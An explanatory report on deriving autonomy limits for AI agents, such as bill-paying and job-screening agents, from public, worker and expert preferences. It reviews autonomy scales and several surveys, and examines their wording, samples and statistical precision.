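# Setting autonomy limits for AI agents from public and stakeholder preferences

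## Autonomy limits and the data proposed for setting them

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps towards a goal, using software tools, and takes some of its actions without a human deciding on them. A program that finds an electricity bill in its user's email, checks it and pays it is an agent, but a chatbot that only explains the bill is not. An autonomy limit is a rule that sets which actions an agent may take alone and which it must leave to a human. When an agent reaches such a limit, it defers, which means it stops and lets a human approve, choose or take over.

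Developers, employers, banks and legislators currently write most of the limits on AI agents' autonomy. One proposal is instead to ask people how much autonomy they accept for each task and derive the limits from their answers.

OpenAI had to choose a limit of this kind in November 2026, when it let its personal agents, called Dots, spend money. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items, sees the total, picks a card and confirms with, say, a fingerprint, according to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026). On 2 December, OpenAI extended Wallet to American subscribers on its Plus plan, as *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported. In a statement quoted by Steele, the company expects users in time to delegate purchases entirely, within spending limits, categories or periods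 that they set beforehand. If that happens, someone will have to decide how far to move the limit.

### Two cases

An agent that pays its user's bills can act alone, ask for approval or hand over the decision. If it acts alone, it reads the electricity bill, compares it with last month's and pays. If it asks for approval, it prepares the payment, shows the user the amount and the payee, and waits for a yes. If it hands over, for example because the bill has doubled, it stops and leaves the user to decide whether to pay or call the company. Both approval and handing over involve the user, who only judges the agent's proposal when asked for approval but makes the decision from scratch after a handover.

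The other case is an agent that screens job applicants for an employer. It acts alone when it rejects an applicant who lacks a required licence and sends the rejection email. It asks for approval when it proposes a shortlist, which a recruiter confirms before any applicant hears the result. It hands over when a career history fits none of its criteria, passing the whole file to the recruiter without a recommendation.

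The point at which an agent stops for human approval matters as much as whether it stops. In *AI agents are entering recruitment. Where should human judgement begin?* (2026), the recruitment trade site Onrec separates drafting a message to candidates from deciding who receives it, and advises employers to check a sample of the candidates the system did not select. This check helps because a recruiter who approves a shortlist sees only the people on it and would not notice an applicant the agent had wrongly dropped.

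### Five roles for the user

Asking people how much autonomy they accept requires a scale of autonomy levels, ordered from "the human does it" to "the agent does it alone". The literature has several. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, sorts them by whether they grade the agent's performance on tasks, the agent's role towards the user, or the user's role towards the agent. A "level 4" on one scale need not match a "level 4" on another. From here on, this report uses the scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which grades the user's role. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) uses the same scale to classify agents already on the market.

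At level 1, the user is an operator who plans and directs the work. The agent helps on request and may suggest an action, but it does not carry it out until the user agrees. At level 2, the user is a collaborator. The user and the agent both plan and work, often in parallel, and the user can edit anything the agent produces or take over its part at any time.

At level 3, the user is a consultant. The agent leads for long stretches and asks the user for preferences, expertise and direction. The user can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take control. At level 4, the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it meets a failure it cannot resolve, lacks a password, or needs approval for a consequential action. The user can specify in advance which actions need approval. At level 5, the user is an observer who can only read a log of the agent's actions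 and press an emergency off-switch.

Applied to the two cases, the scale looks roughly like this.

| Level and user's role | Paying the user's bills | Screening job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user pays each bill; the agent looks up a due date on request | The recruiter reads every application; the agent summarises one on request |
| 2. Collaborator | The agent prepares the utility bills while the user deals with a disputed one | The agent checks licences while the recruiter reads cover letters |
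| 3. Consultant | The agent runs the month's payments and asks which bill comes first when money is short | The agent ranks applicants and asks how to weigh experience against qualifications |
| 4. Approver | The agent pays, but stops for a signature on a new payee or a large sum | The agent screens, but stops for a signature before rejections go out |
| 5. Observer | The agent pays everything; the user reads the log | The agent rejects and invites; the recruiter reads the log |

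Level 4, where the user is an approver, includes both an agent that needs approval for every payment and one that needs it only for payments above $500. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* therefore records more detail about each product, including which actions need approval, whether one approval covers all the actions that follow, and whether the user can revoke it. Feng and colleagues list the question of how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval as an open problem. Preference data might supply part of the answer, since how consequential an action is depends partly on how much people mind it.

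Feng and colleagues built the scale to support their claim that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. They describe five agents that have the same model, tools, computer and request, which is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022. The agents differ only in what they leave to the user. At level 2, the user keeps the data analysis and delegates the reading to the agent. At level 4, the agent picks the datasets itself and stops for logins, an access key and confirmation of the report's format. An agent that must consult its user before each step can therefore have little autonomy even if it is very capable, and a weak agent can run unattended if the work is simple and well defined.

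They also separate autonomy from agency, which they understand as the capacity to act intentionally and which depends on an agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator has little agency but may still run all day without supervision. Either requiring approval or withholding the means of payment will therefore keep an agent from paying a bill on its own. American financial firms have recently favoured withholding. JPMorganChase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all said within one week that outside agents cannot move customers' money, though authorised connectors can still read balances, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026).

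The proposal to ask people depends on the claim that developers can choose an agent's autonomy level by design. If the level simply followed from the agent's capability, engineers could determine the limit with a test, and there would be no reason to ask anyone. The claim seems right, but it does not imply that every level is sensible for every agent. Feng and colleagues accept that capability and environment influence autonomy. They think level 1 suits high-stakes expert work, level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions, and the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases.

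Their own proposal for measuring autonomy somewhat blurs the line between autonomy and capability. An evaluator runs the agent on benchmark tasks without help, then adds user involvement round by round until the agent reaches a set score. The least involvement that suffices determines the agent's autonomy level. This measures how much help an agent needs, which is close to capability, whereas an autonomy limit governs how often the developer makes the agent stop and ask.

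### Whom to ask

A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the limit, including the user, the person the action affects, the worker who does the task now, and the wider public. In the bill-paying case, these are mostly the same person. The user saves time, loses money if the agent pays a fraudulent invoice, and usually paid the bills before the agent did. The user can also be legally responsible. *Grok Bot Calls Customer Service, but Humans Remain on the Hook* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the terms of Grok Bot, an agent that telephones businesses and negotiates bills, leave users responsible for its calls. Others, such as a spouse who shares the account or a bank that must sort out a disputed payment, have a smaller stake.

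The groups have different interests in how job applicants are screened. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request to the agent, which here is the employer or its recruiter. The employer saves time and bears part of the harm from a bad shortlist. The applicant, who requested nothing, is harmed by a wrong rejection and may never learn that it happened. Applicants may not want the lowest level of autonomy, since some may trust a consistent program more than a tired recruiter. But they have reason to care about human review. According to Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026), data from the hiring-software firm Greenhouse show that job seekers accept AI interviews only with human review and clear rules. Recruiters may be glad to hand over the sorting but want to keep the judgement. The wider public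 consists largely of past and future applicants, and also has an interest in fair hiring.

The scale has a gap because all five of its roles are for the recruiter. Moving the agent from level 5 to level 1 gives the applicant a human reader, which may be valuable, but it gives the applicant no say. A survey that asks people to choose a level for "screening job applicants" should therefore tell them whether to answer as the recruiter, as the applicant or as a citizen, since the same person could reasonably give a different answer in each role.

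Researchers also consult specialists, more for their knowledge than for their interests. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining specialists' estimates, such as how often a screening agent would reject a qualified applicant. These estimates are relevant to setting the autonomy limit, but they are not preferences about it.

### From question to rule

Turning people's preferences into a rule that stops an agent takes five steps: choosing the tasks, asking people about them, combining their answers, setting a threshold, and mapping the result to the agent's actions.

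People's wishes differ from task to task, so the first step is to choose the tasks. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) imagine a woman called Maya who approves four of her agent's jobs with a tap, including a cheaper flight and a dinner recipe, but hesitates when it offers to adjust her blood-pressure medication. For their survey they wrote 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life, and checked the areas against the categories of the American Time Use Survey. The tasks on any such list determine how specific the eventual rule can be. "Paying household bills" is one task on a questionnaire, but it covers reading email, scheduling a payment, adding a new payee and disputing a charge, and a person may feel differently about each.

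Wheeler and colleagues gave 289 American adults with some experience of AI a common definition of an agent and had each of them judge nine scenarios, one drawn at random from each area. They asked respondents to suppose that an AI system could do the task completely, and to say "how much of the task would you want it to do" on a five-point scale from none to the entire amount. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (2026) measures preferred autonomy more directly. In that study, 126 drivers, most of them in Germany, rated the level of autonomy they wanted for each function of an agent in a car, such as overtaking the vehicle ahead.

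Answers like these are stated preferences, which are what people say they want when asked. Revealed preferences are what people's choices suggest they want, as when a user switches off approval requests after a week. Considered judgements are opinions people hold after receiving balanced information and discussing the issue. Deliberative polls try to measure considered judgements by surveying a representative sample before and after participants are briefed, question experts and talk in small groups.

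It also matters why someone says no. A performance-based objection fades if the AI is good enough at the task, but a principle-based objection remains however good it is. The supposition in Wheeler and colleagues' question only partly sets performance aside, because a system can do a task completely and still do it badly. Their follow-up question listed the consequences of AI errors as one reason for wanting little or no automation, alongside reasons such as enjoying the task. A limit that rests on performance-based objections will need revising as agents improve.

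Suppose 100 people each name the highest level of autonomy they would accept for an agent paying a regular bill. Ten say level 1, fifteen say level 2, twenty say level 3, forty say level 4 and fifteen say level 5. If anyone who accepts a level also accepts every lower one, then 15 people accept level 5, 55 accept level 4, 75 accept level 3 and 90 accept level 2. The acceptance threshold, *t*, is the share of people who must accept a level before an agent may use it. If *A(L)* is the share who accept level *L*, the limit is the highest *L* for which *A(L)* ≥ *t*. The limit is level 4 with a threshold of one half, level 3 with two thirds and level 2 with 80 per cent. The answers are the same in all three cases, and they give no reason to prefer one threshold to another.

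The last step is to turn the result into instructions that an agent can follow, and the wording of the question makes this difficult. Someone who wants an agent to do "a lot" of the bill-paying may want it to do all the preparation and leave every payment for approval. Someone else may give the same answer but want the agent to pay most bills without review and leave two of them alone. Wheeler and colleagues argue that delegation is a configuration of execution (who does the work), collaboration (how far the two sides share it), leadership (who leads) and authority (who has the final word), rather than a single quantity. If they are right, an answer about the amount of work does not settle who has the final word, which an autonomy limit must specify. A question about autonomy levels comes closer to settling this, provided that respondents understand the levels.

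### Three uses of the result

The rule that the chain produces could be a binding limit, which the user cannot raise. Feng and colleagues describe a document that could set such a limit. Their autonomy certificate is a digital document that states the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, tools and environment. The developer chooses a level and submits the agent with evidence that it stays at or below that level. An outside body tests this and issues the certificate, which must be renewed after a change such as a new tool. If preference data were binding, people's answers would cap the level, rather than the developer's choice.

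The rule could also be a default that the user can change. In June 2026, Visa and OpenAI announced payment controls that would let users set spending caps, merchant restrictions and approval requirements, according to Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026). Survey answers could determine the initial values of such settings for new users. Alternatively, a company or regulator could weigh the answers together with error rates, expert estimates and legal duties, and could overrule them.

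Some of these uses need better data than others. A bill-payer who notices a poor default can change it in a few minutes in a settings menu. A binding limit applies even to people who disagree with it, so it needs stronger support, including response stability, meaning that people tend to give the same answer to the same question at different times. Even stable answers might not give such a limit authority over those who disagree.

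In the screening case, a default is also weaker than it sounds, because the user who can change it is the employer. If a survey of the public led a vendor to ship its screening agent at level 4, with a recruiter's signature required before any rejection, an employer in a hurry could move it to level 5 the same day, and the applicants would bear most of the risk. With bills, by contrast, the person who loosens the setting is usually the one who bears the loss from a mistake.

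## Surveys that ask the public task by task

Lubars and Tan (2019) began the practice of asking people how much of each task they would hand to AI. Their survey, reported in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, covered 100 tasks drawn from research papers, press coverage, well-known occupations and daily life. They proposed that four factors explain willingness to delegate: a person's motivation to do the task, its difficulty, its risk, and trust in the AI. They gathered about 1,000 responses on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each respondent rated a task on these factors and then chose among no AI assistance, human lead with AI assistance, AI lead with human assistance, and full automation.

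Respondents most often chose to have a human lead with help from AI, and none of the 100 tasks had an average rating of full automation. Of the factors they rated, trust in the AI's ability correlated most strongly with willingness to delegate. But each task had only about five answers in each of two versions of the survey, and people agreed very little. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.063 when respondents imagined doing the task themselves and 0.174 when they imagined asking someone else to do it. Cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner were among the most disputed tasks. The averages for single tasks therefore mean little, though researchers still use the format.

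### Want, need and permit

Lubars and Tan asked "what level of AI/machine assistance would you prefer", a question about what people want for themselves. Someone who loves cooking may want no help with it but not mind if a neighbour's agent orders every meal. A recruiter may want an agent that rejects unsuitable applicants overnight but still think, as a citizen, that no employer should have one. An autonomy limit concerns what agents are allowed to do, so these preferences are only indirect evidence of where to set it.

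Other questions are about what a task needs. Wheeler and colleagues asked their respondents "how much collaboration between you and the AI would be needed for successful completion", with answers from "no collaboration" to "essential collaboration". These are lay estimates of a fact about the task, so they can be wrong, and they ought to change as agents improve. Wheeler and colleagues call the result "desired collaboration", but a person can think their involvement necessary without desiring it. For example, learning ranked third of nine areas for how much work people wanted AI to do, and close to the top for how much collaboration they thought necessary. These rankings are compatible, since someone learning Spanish has to do the exercises themselves.

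Surveys ask directly about a limit only when they ask what people would permit. *Why (not) use AI?* (Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues, 2025) pairs such a question with one about personal use. The study recruited 197 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each judged five uses of AI, either in jobs that humans now do or in personal health. For each use, they answered "Do you think a technology like this should be developed?" and later said whether they would use it if it existed.

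Mun and colleagues coded yes as 1 and no as −1, so a mean of *m* corresponds to a share of (1 + *m*)/2 who said yes. For an AI telemarketer the means were 0.26 for development and −0.08 for use, so 63 per cent thought it should be developed and 46 per cent would use it. All five health applications also had more support for development than for personal use. More people would use an AI schoolteacher (43 per cent) than thought one should be developed (38 per cent), though among 100 people this gap may be due to chance.

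The telemarketer question also doesn't specify the respondent's role. Someone might "use its service" as a company making sales calls or as a person who answers one at home. Support for developing a system also doesn't specify what the system may do alone. One participant opposed an AI that decides who is eligible for government benefits, but would have accepted it if it only read and screened applications without making decisions.

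If a user says "I would not want this" about an agent that pays their bills, that answer is close to a limit for their own agent, because they bear most of the risk. Such answers are a much worse guide for an agent that screens job applicants. Recruiters can say how much of the sorting they want to hand over, but their answers don't cover the applicants' preferences.

### What AI users want across nine areas of life

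Wheeler and colleagues collected their data between April and July 2026, first through their own professional and personal contacts and then, when too few people responded, through Prolific. They asked how much of a task people wanted an AI to do and scored the answers from 0 (none) to 4 (the entire amount). The averages for the nine areas were as follows.

| Area | Mean (0 to 4) | One of its five scenarios |
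|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Finding and booking flights and hotels |
| Communication | 2.37 | Scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Making flashcards and quizzes |
| Household | 2.09 | Adjusting heating and lighting |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Cancelling or renewing subscriptions |
| Workplace | 1.96 | Reviewing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Tracking medication |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Drafting stories or articles |
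| Mental health | 1.51 | Journaling |

A score of 2 means "a moderate amount", so in most areas the average respondent wanted a moderate amount of automation. But respondents disagreed a good deal. In personal finance, 18.7 per cent of answers were "none" and 17.0 per cent were "the entire amount", so a limit set at the average would suit neither group. In mental health, nearly a third wanted no automation.

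These figures are of little direct help with either running case. None of the 45 scenarios was about paying bills. The closest finance scenarios were managing subscriptions and monitoring credit scores and payment schedules. Others included analysing financial statements, which moves no money. A hiring scenario covered reviewing applicants, evaluating résumés and organising candidates for consideration. It put the respondent in the recruiter's position and did not mention rejecting anyone. The workplace average also includes a scenario in which the AI helps a person search for and apply to jobs.

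### How precise the task ratings are

A rule that sets limits task by task needs a reliable figure for each task, and here the design of the survey matters. The 289 respondents made 2,601 judgements between them, or about 58 for each of the 45 tasks. Across all the judgements, 16.0 per cent were "none", 17.7 per cent "a little", 25.6 per cent "a moderate amount", 25.8 per cent "a lot" and 15.0 per cent "the entire amount". That distribution has a standard deviation *s* of about 1.29. The 95 per cent margin of error for the mean of one task is then

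1.96 × *s*/√*n* = 1.96 × 1.29/√58 ≈ 0.33.

Tasks in the same area were given to different people, so the means of two tasks must differ by about 0.47 (0.33 × √2) before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. That is more than half the gap between travel and mental health, the survey's two extremes. The 45 tasks also form 990 pairs, and about 50 of these would pass this test by chance even if people felt the same about every task. Most of the tasks therefore cannot be ranked using these data. Wheeler and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between single tasks are underpowered.

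The problem is worse for a rule based on the share of people who accept something. With 58 answers, a share of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so the true share could easily be above or below a threshold of 50 or 60 per cent.

The averages for whole areas are more precise, since each is based on 289 answers and has a margin of error of about 0.15. Mental health is clearly below everything else, and travel and communication are clearly above the workplace, physical health and creative work. The five areas from household to creative work lie within 0.16 of one another, so their order means little. To bring the margin for each task down to 0.1, a survey with the same design would need about 640 answers per task, or some 3,200 respondents, which a large company or a regulator could afford.

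### What goes with wanting more automation

Wheeler and colleagues also examined what predicts these preferences, using a regression model that accounts for each person answering nine times. Trust in the AI had by far the strongest association. Other things equal, each step up the five-point trust scale predicted a score 0.47 points higher on the automation scale, so two steps of trust correspond to about the same difference as that between mental health and travel. Each step of willingness to let the AI lead predicted a score 0.20 points higher, and having already used AI for the task predicted one 0.16 points higher. Expected savings had a smaller positive association (0.07 per step), and worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling had a negative one of about the same size.

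Concern about privacy was highest in mental health and personal finance, but neither that concern nor a task's effect on the well-being of others predicted anything once the model accounted for the other factors. We can infer little about job applicants from the well-being result, because the question covered only "the people you care about".

These figures don't establish what causes people to want more automation. Respondents always rated their trust a few minutes after saying how much automation they wanted, and those who had just asked for a lot may have been reluctant to admit to distrusting the system. People who have used AI for a task may also have done so because they were already happy to delegate it. If trust does affect the preference, though, a limit based on these answers will change as agents gain or lose a good reputation, deserved or not.

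### Who does the work, who leads and who decides

The same respondents wanted the AI to do a moderate share of the work but to take less than a moderate leading role. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "a moderate amount", their average answer was about 3.06 for how much of the task the AI should do and 2.65 for "how much would you want the AI to take a leading role" in a joint effort.

Wheeler and colleagues did not ask people to rate who should have final authority, which matters most for an autonomy limit. The evidence comes from an open question about how people would like the AI to do the task, which they put only to those who wanted at least some automation. Of 2,156 usable answers, 66.2 per cent described help or collaboration, 48.0 per cent described the AI carrying out the task itself, and 25.6 per cent described both. Some people described limits specific enough for a designer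 to use. One wanted the agent to find and coordinate appointment times but ask for approval before confirming any of them. Another would let an agent cancel a subscription alone, provided it showed proof afterwards.

Wheeler and colleagues conclude that participants often wanted to keep oversight or the final say. Their count gives weaker support than "often" suggests, since only 8.8 per cent of the answers explicitly kept review, approval, choice or an override for the human. But nobody had prompted the respondents to think about approval, and many may have taken it for granted, so the 8.8 per cent is best read as a minimum.

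Far more people choose approval when researchers offer it as an option. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that gathers public views on AI, devoted the sixth round of its Global Dialogues to agents. Its *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that in high-stakes settings, such as handling money, suggesting medical actions and organising family logistics, around eight in ten participants preferred systems that ask before acting, even if that made them slower. Ninety-four per cent of those who use AI daily at work wanted a person to step in when it makes an error, and three-quarters of participants thought automatic refunds for financial mistakes very important.

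In Consumer Reports' *Artificial Intelligence in Financial Services 2025 Survey* (2026), 45 per cent of American respondents said they would be more comfortable with an agent that makes financial decisions for them if they could approve each action beforehand. Respondents could choose any number of eleven such conditions. Slightly more chose being able to reach a human who could override the agent (47 per cent), and slightly fewer chose full reimbursement for mistakes (44 per cent) or an easy way to undo any action (43 per cent). A quarter said nothing would make them comfortable.

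The share of people who want an agent to ask for approval is about 9 per cent when they have to think of it themselves, 45 per cent when it is on a list of safeguards, and 80 per cent when the alternative is a faster agent that does not ask. The samples and tasks also differ, so the wording cannot explain the whole gap. A company looking for majority support for approval requests could find it in the Global Dialogues but not in the Consumer Reports survey. The list of safeguards is probably the more informative format for setting limits, because it suggests that many people care about getting their money back at least as much as about being asked. A choice between asking and speed cannot show this.

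### Comfort with agents that handle money

Consumer Reports also came closest to the bill-paying case. After explaining that AI agents act on a person's goals and on changing circumstances, "not just fixed rules", it asked how comfortable people would be with an agent doing each of five tasks on their behalf "without needing your approval each time". The answers ran from "very comfortable" to "very uncomfortable", with an "unsure" option. The agent in this question clearly acts alone, so the answers are easier to turn into a limit than answers about amounts of work.

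Most people were uncomfortable with each of the five tasks. The shares were 56 per cent for switching to a cheaper insurance or credit option, 57 per cent for moving money between their own accounts to avoid fees, 62 per cent for buying and selling investments, 64 per cent for buying routine products or services, and 74 per cent for applying for a loan or credit card. Between 11 and 14 per cent were unsure about each.

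These figures probably overstate the resistance to an agent that pays the electricity bill. In each of the five tasks, the agent also decides whether to act, after finding a better deal, noticing that something is running low, or concluding that the person might need more credit. A bill is money the user already owes, and many people have long let their bank pay it by direct debit. But an agent that reads invoices in an email account could pay a forged one. Direct debit does not carry this risk in the same way, and the survey did not present it to respondents.

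They had almost no experience with agents either. One per cent said they had used a financial service in which AI acted for them without fixed rules, and most of those described ordinary automation such as overdraft protection. The interviews took place in September and October 2025, a year before OpenAI let its Dots agents spend money.

Only 6 per cent of respondents thought the consumer should bear the most responsibility if an agent acted without specific approval and caused a loss, while a third named the financial company that provided the agent. The terms of service of some current agents assign responsibility differently. People who assume the company will pay may accept more autonomy than they would if they knew they would bear the loss.

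### What the public would permit

For decisions about other people, the most direct evidence comes from the National AI Opinion Monitor, a series of surveys led by researchers at Rutgers University. They surveyed 5,154 American adults between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or an earlier medical procedure. Depending on the decision, 45 to 54 per cent wanted AI to play no part. The share who would let AI assist but not make the final decision was 34 per cent for hiring and 26 per cent for parole.

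Less than 44 per cent of respondents would let AI either assist with hiring or make the decision. A rule that required acceptance by half of respondents would therefore keep AI out of hiring altogether, even a program that only summarises applications for a recruiter who reads them all. Some of the remaining respondents were presumably undecided, and the rule would have to specify how to count them.

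The middle answer is also very broad. It covers both a screening agent that summarises one application on request and an agent that sorts 2,000 applications, drafts the rejections and waits for a signature, because both leave the final decision to the recruiter. These are levels 1 and 4 on Feng and colleagues' scale, and someone who accepts "assistance" may have had only level 1 in mind. The survey does establish that very few Americans would accept level 5 for hiring, where the recruiter only reads the log.

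This aversion to AI making final decisions dates back to at least 2023, when Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views on use of AI in hiring* found that a large majority opposed it in hiring. Views on letting AI review applications were more mixed. Rutgers' *Report Finds Broad Adoption of AI in New Jersey* found that in the summer of 2025, 7 to 9 per cent of New Jersey residents thought AI should make final decisions on the same five matters.

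This pattern also appears outside the United States. In March and April 2026, the Czech polling institute CVVM asked people whether they preferred no AI, AI that assists humans or AI that works entirely on its own in a range of areas. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that only a small proportion supported full autonomy in any area. Opposition to any use of AI ranged from 8 per cent for severe weather forecasts to 60 per cent for decisions on how to govern the state. For identifying criminal suspects it was 16 per cent, far below the American figures for parole. The gap may reflect differences between the tasks as well as between the countries, since identifying a suspect is a step in an investigation that humans continue, whereas a parole decision settles whether someone goes free.

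Many people who reject AI in these decisions use it themselves. In the 2026 survey, 72 per cent of adults had used at least one major AI tool and 27 per cent used AI every day. This adoption may mean that people are comfortable with AI for the tasks they choose to give it, but it does not show that they accept AI in these decisions. Rutgers also found that 76 per cent wanted employers to disclose when AI evaluates workers or applicants, and that fewer than 6 per cent disagreed. Disclosure therefore has far broader support than any particular level of autonomy in hiring.

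### Who answered, and what the answers can support

The surveys differ as much in their respondents as in their questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Main question | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeler and colleagues | 289 US adults with AI experience | Want | Comparing broad areas of life among AI users |
| Consumer Reports | 4,073 US adults, random sample | Want (comfort) | National shares for five money tasks |
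| Collective Intelligence Project | About 1,000 people in some 70 countries | Want | Checking whether a wish for approval is widespread |
| Mun and colleagues | 197 people on Prolific | Permit and want | Showing that the two answers diverge |
| Rutgers | 5,154 US adults, online quotas | Permit | Approximate national shares for decisions about people |

Consumer Reports has the best sample. Its respondents came from a panel recruited by NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, which selects households at random with known probabilities. NORC interviewed some by telephone, which brings in people without internet access. A sample like this has a meaningful margin of error, here about two percentage points, so the 56 per cent who were uncomfortable represent a majority of American adults, at least for that wording in the autumn of 2025.

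The Rutgers researchers surveyed people who had volunteered for online surveys, filled quotas for gender, age, race, ethnicity and region, and then weighted the answers to match the population. Weighting corrects only for the traits it includes, not for other differences between people who sign up for online surveys and people who don't. Fewer than 10 per cent of respondents would give AI the final call, and no plausible bias in the sample would turn that into a majority. But between 45 and 54 per cent want no AI at all, and a bias of a few points could move that share across 50 per cent. The survey also found that the two parties had swapped positions on confidence in AI since 2024 and that respondents scored low on a quiz about the technology, which raises separate doubts about how settled and informed their answers are.

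The sample in Wheeler and colleagues' survey leans heavily towards people who like AI. Fifty-four per cent used chatbots such as ChatGPT at least daily, twice the rate of daily AI use that Rutgers found among American adults, and 62 per cent had a positive attitude to AI. This bias may vary by task. Consumer Reports found that recent chatbot users were much more likely than others to be very comfortable with AI that gives driving directions (47 against 25 per cent), but only slightly more likely to be very comfortable with an algorithm that sets their car insurance premium from driving data (6 against 4 per cent). If attitudes to agents follow the same pattern, the survey's averages for travel are probably too high for the general public, and those for personal finance less so.

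The Collective Intelligence Project's *Global Dialogues* also recruits online, drawing participants from Prolific for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a platform for group discussion. The organisers call the sample for the agents round stratified and representative, but 1,000 people in about 70 countries averages about 14 per country. The sample is large enough to show that the preference for agents that ask first extends beyond the United States, but too small in each country for a bank in Kenya or Japan to learn what its customers want. The organisers themselves report that demands for oversight often vary with how much a society trusts its institutions or its technology companies.

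The Consumer Reports survey is the best of these sources for the default settings of a bill-paying agent, and its results favour having the agent ask the user before acting on its own initiative. A developer could cheaply test the narrower case of a bill the user already owes by asking the same panel about amounts below and above a stated sum, with and without a refund guarantee. The Rutgers results count against letting a screening agent reject applicants unsupervised, but setting a finer limit would require a survey question that describes what the recruiter still does. The limit would also have to account for people whose views rest on firsthand knowledge of the work, and researchers have asked workers similar questions about their own jobs.

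## Ratings from workers and from experts

Workers and AI experts know different things about a task. Someone who has screened job applicants for ten years knows how often a strong candidate has an odd-looking career history, while an AI researcher is more likely to know how an agent would misread it. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) reports both groups' ratings of the same tasks. Its database, WORKBank, covers 844 tasks in 104 occupations, with ratings from 1,500 American workers and 52 AI experts, all from the first five months of 2025.

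### How WORKBank collects its ratings

The tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Shao and colleagues used a language model to pick out tasks that people can do on a computer, and dropped those that workers do less than once a month. That left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. The final database covers only occupations with at least ten participating workers.

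The survey opened with a short spoken interview to get workers thinking about their actual working day before they rated anything. They described their job and tools, the three tasks that take most of their time, and how they imagined using AI. They then rated tasks from their own occupation, skipping any they had never done. For each task, they said how worried they would be about their job if an AI could do the task completely, and how much they enjoyed doing it. After that, they answered the main question, "how much do you want an AI to do it for you?", on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely). This order probably produces more thoughtful answers than asking the main question alone, but it also makes workers think about job loss just before they answer.

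A further question asked "how much of your collaboration would be needed to complete this task effectively". The answers form the Human Agency Scale.

| Level | What it means | Answer offered to workers |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | The agent does the whole task alone | No collaboration needed |
| H2 | The agent does best with a little human input | Limited |
| H3 | Human and agent are equal partners and do better together than either alone | Moderate |
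| H4 | The agent needs human input to finish the task | Considerable |
| H5 | The agent cannot function without continuous human involvement | Essential |

The scale runs in the opposite direction to Feng and colleagues' five user roles, so H1 resembles their level 5 and H5 resembles their level 1. It also measures how much help the agent needs, whereas their levels describe the role a designer gives the user.

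The AI experts rated the same tasks on both scales, judging what agents could do at the time and how much human involvement was necessary. At least two experts rated each task. Twenty-five were PhD students, fifteen worked in industry at companies including Google and xAI, and the rest were postdoctoral researchers and professors.

### Where workers want automation

Workers' average desire for automation was above 3, the midpoint, for 46.1 per cent of tasks, but for only 17.1 per cent of tasks in arts, design and media. Across all tasks, 7 per cent averaged 4 or more and 6 per cent averaged 2 or less. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work.

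In the interviews, 28 per cent of workers expressed fears or other negative feelings about using AI. Of these, 45 per cent distrusted its accuracy or reliability, 23 per cent feared for their jobs, and 16 per cent thought it lacked human qualities. Better agents would presumably reduce the distrust and increase the fear of job loss, so their effect on workers' ratings is hard to predict.

Shao and colleagues crossed the workers' desire with the experts' ratings of capability to sort the tasks into four zones.

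| Zone | Workers' desire | Capability, early 2025 | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automation "Green Light" | High | High | 43.1% |
| Automation "Red Light" | Low | High | 31.6% |
| R&D Opportunity | High | Low | 12.7% |
| Low Priority | Low | Low | 12.6% |

The two high-desire zones together contain 55.8 per cent of tasks, almost ten percentage points more than the share with average ratings above 3. The cutoff must therefore be lower than "above 3", and the zones probably include tasks that average exactly 3. If so, about one in ten of all tasks is in a high-desire zone even though its workers were neutral on average.

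The map also changes as agents improve. Tasks move from "R&D Opportunity" to "Green Light" and from "Low Priority" to "Red Light". In early 2025, experts already put three-quarters of the tasks in the high-capability zones. If agents became capable of every task and workers' wishes stayed the same, those wishes alone would determine the colour, and 56 per cent of tasks would be green and 44 per cent red.

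"Green Light" means only that the people who do a task want to hand it over and that an agent can do it, not that the agent has permission. Screening job applications could fall in the green zone because recruiters want to stop reading 400 a week, even if nobody has asked the applicants. The zones also don't specify an autonomy level. Recruiters may want AI to do "a lot" of the sorting, but that doesn't settle who signs the rejections.

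### How much human involvement workers think the work needs

Workers in 47 of the 104 occupations (45.2 per cent) most often chose H3, the equal partnership. Shao and colleagues also compared the workers' level with the experts' level for each task, and the two matched for 26.9 per cent of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than the experts thought necessary for 47.5 per cent of tasks, and less for about a quarter. The project's website, Stanford SALT Lab's *Future of Work with AI Agents*, reports that workers were two levels above the experts for 16.4 per cent of tasks.

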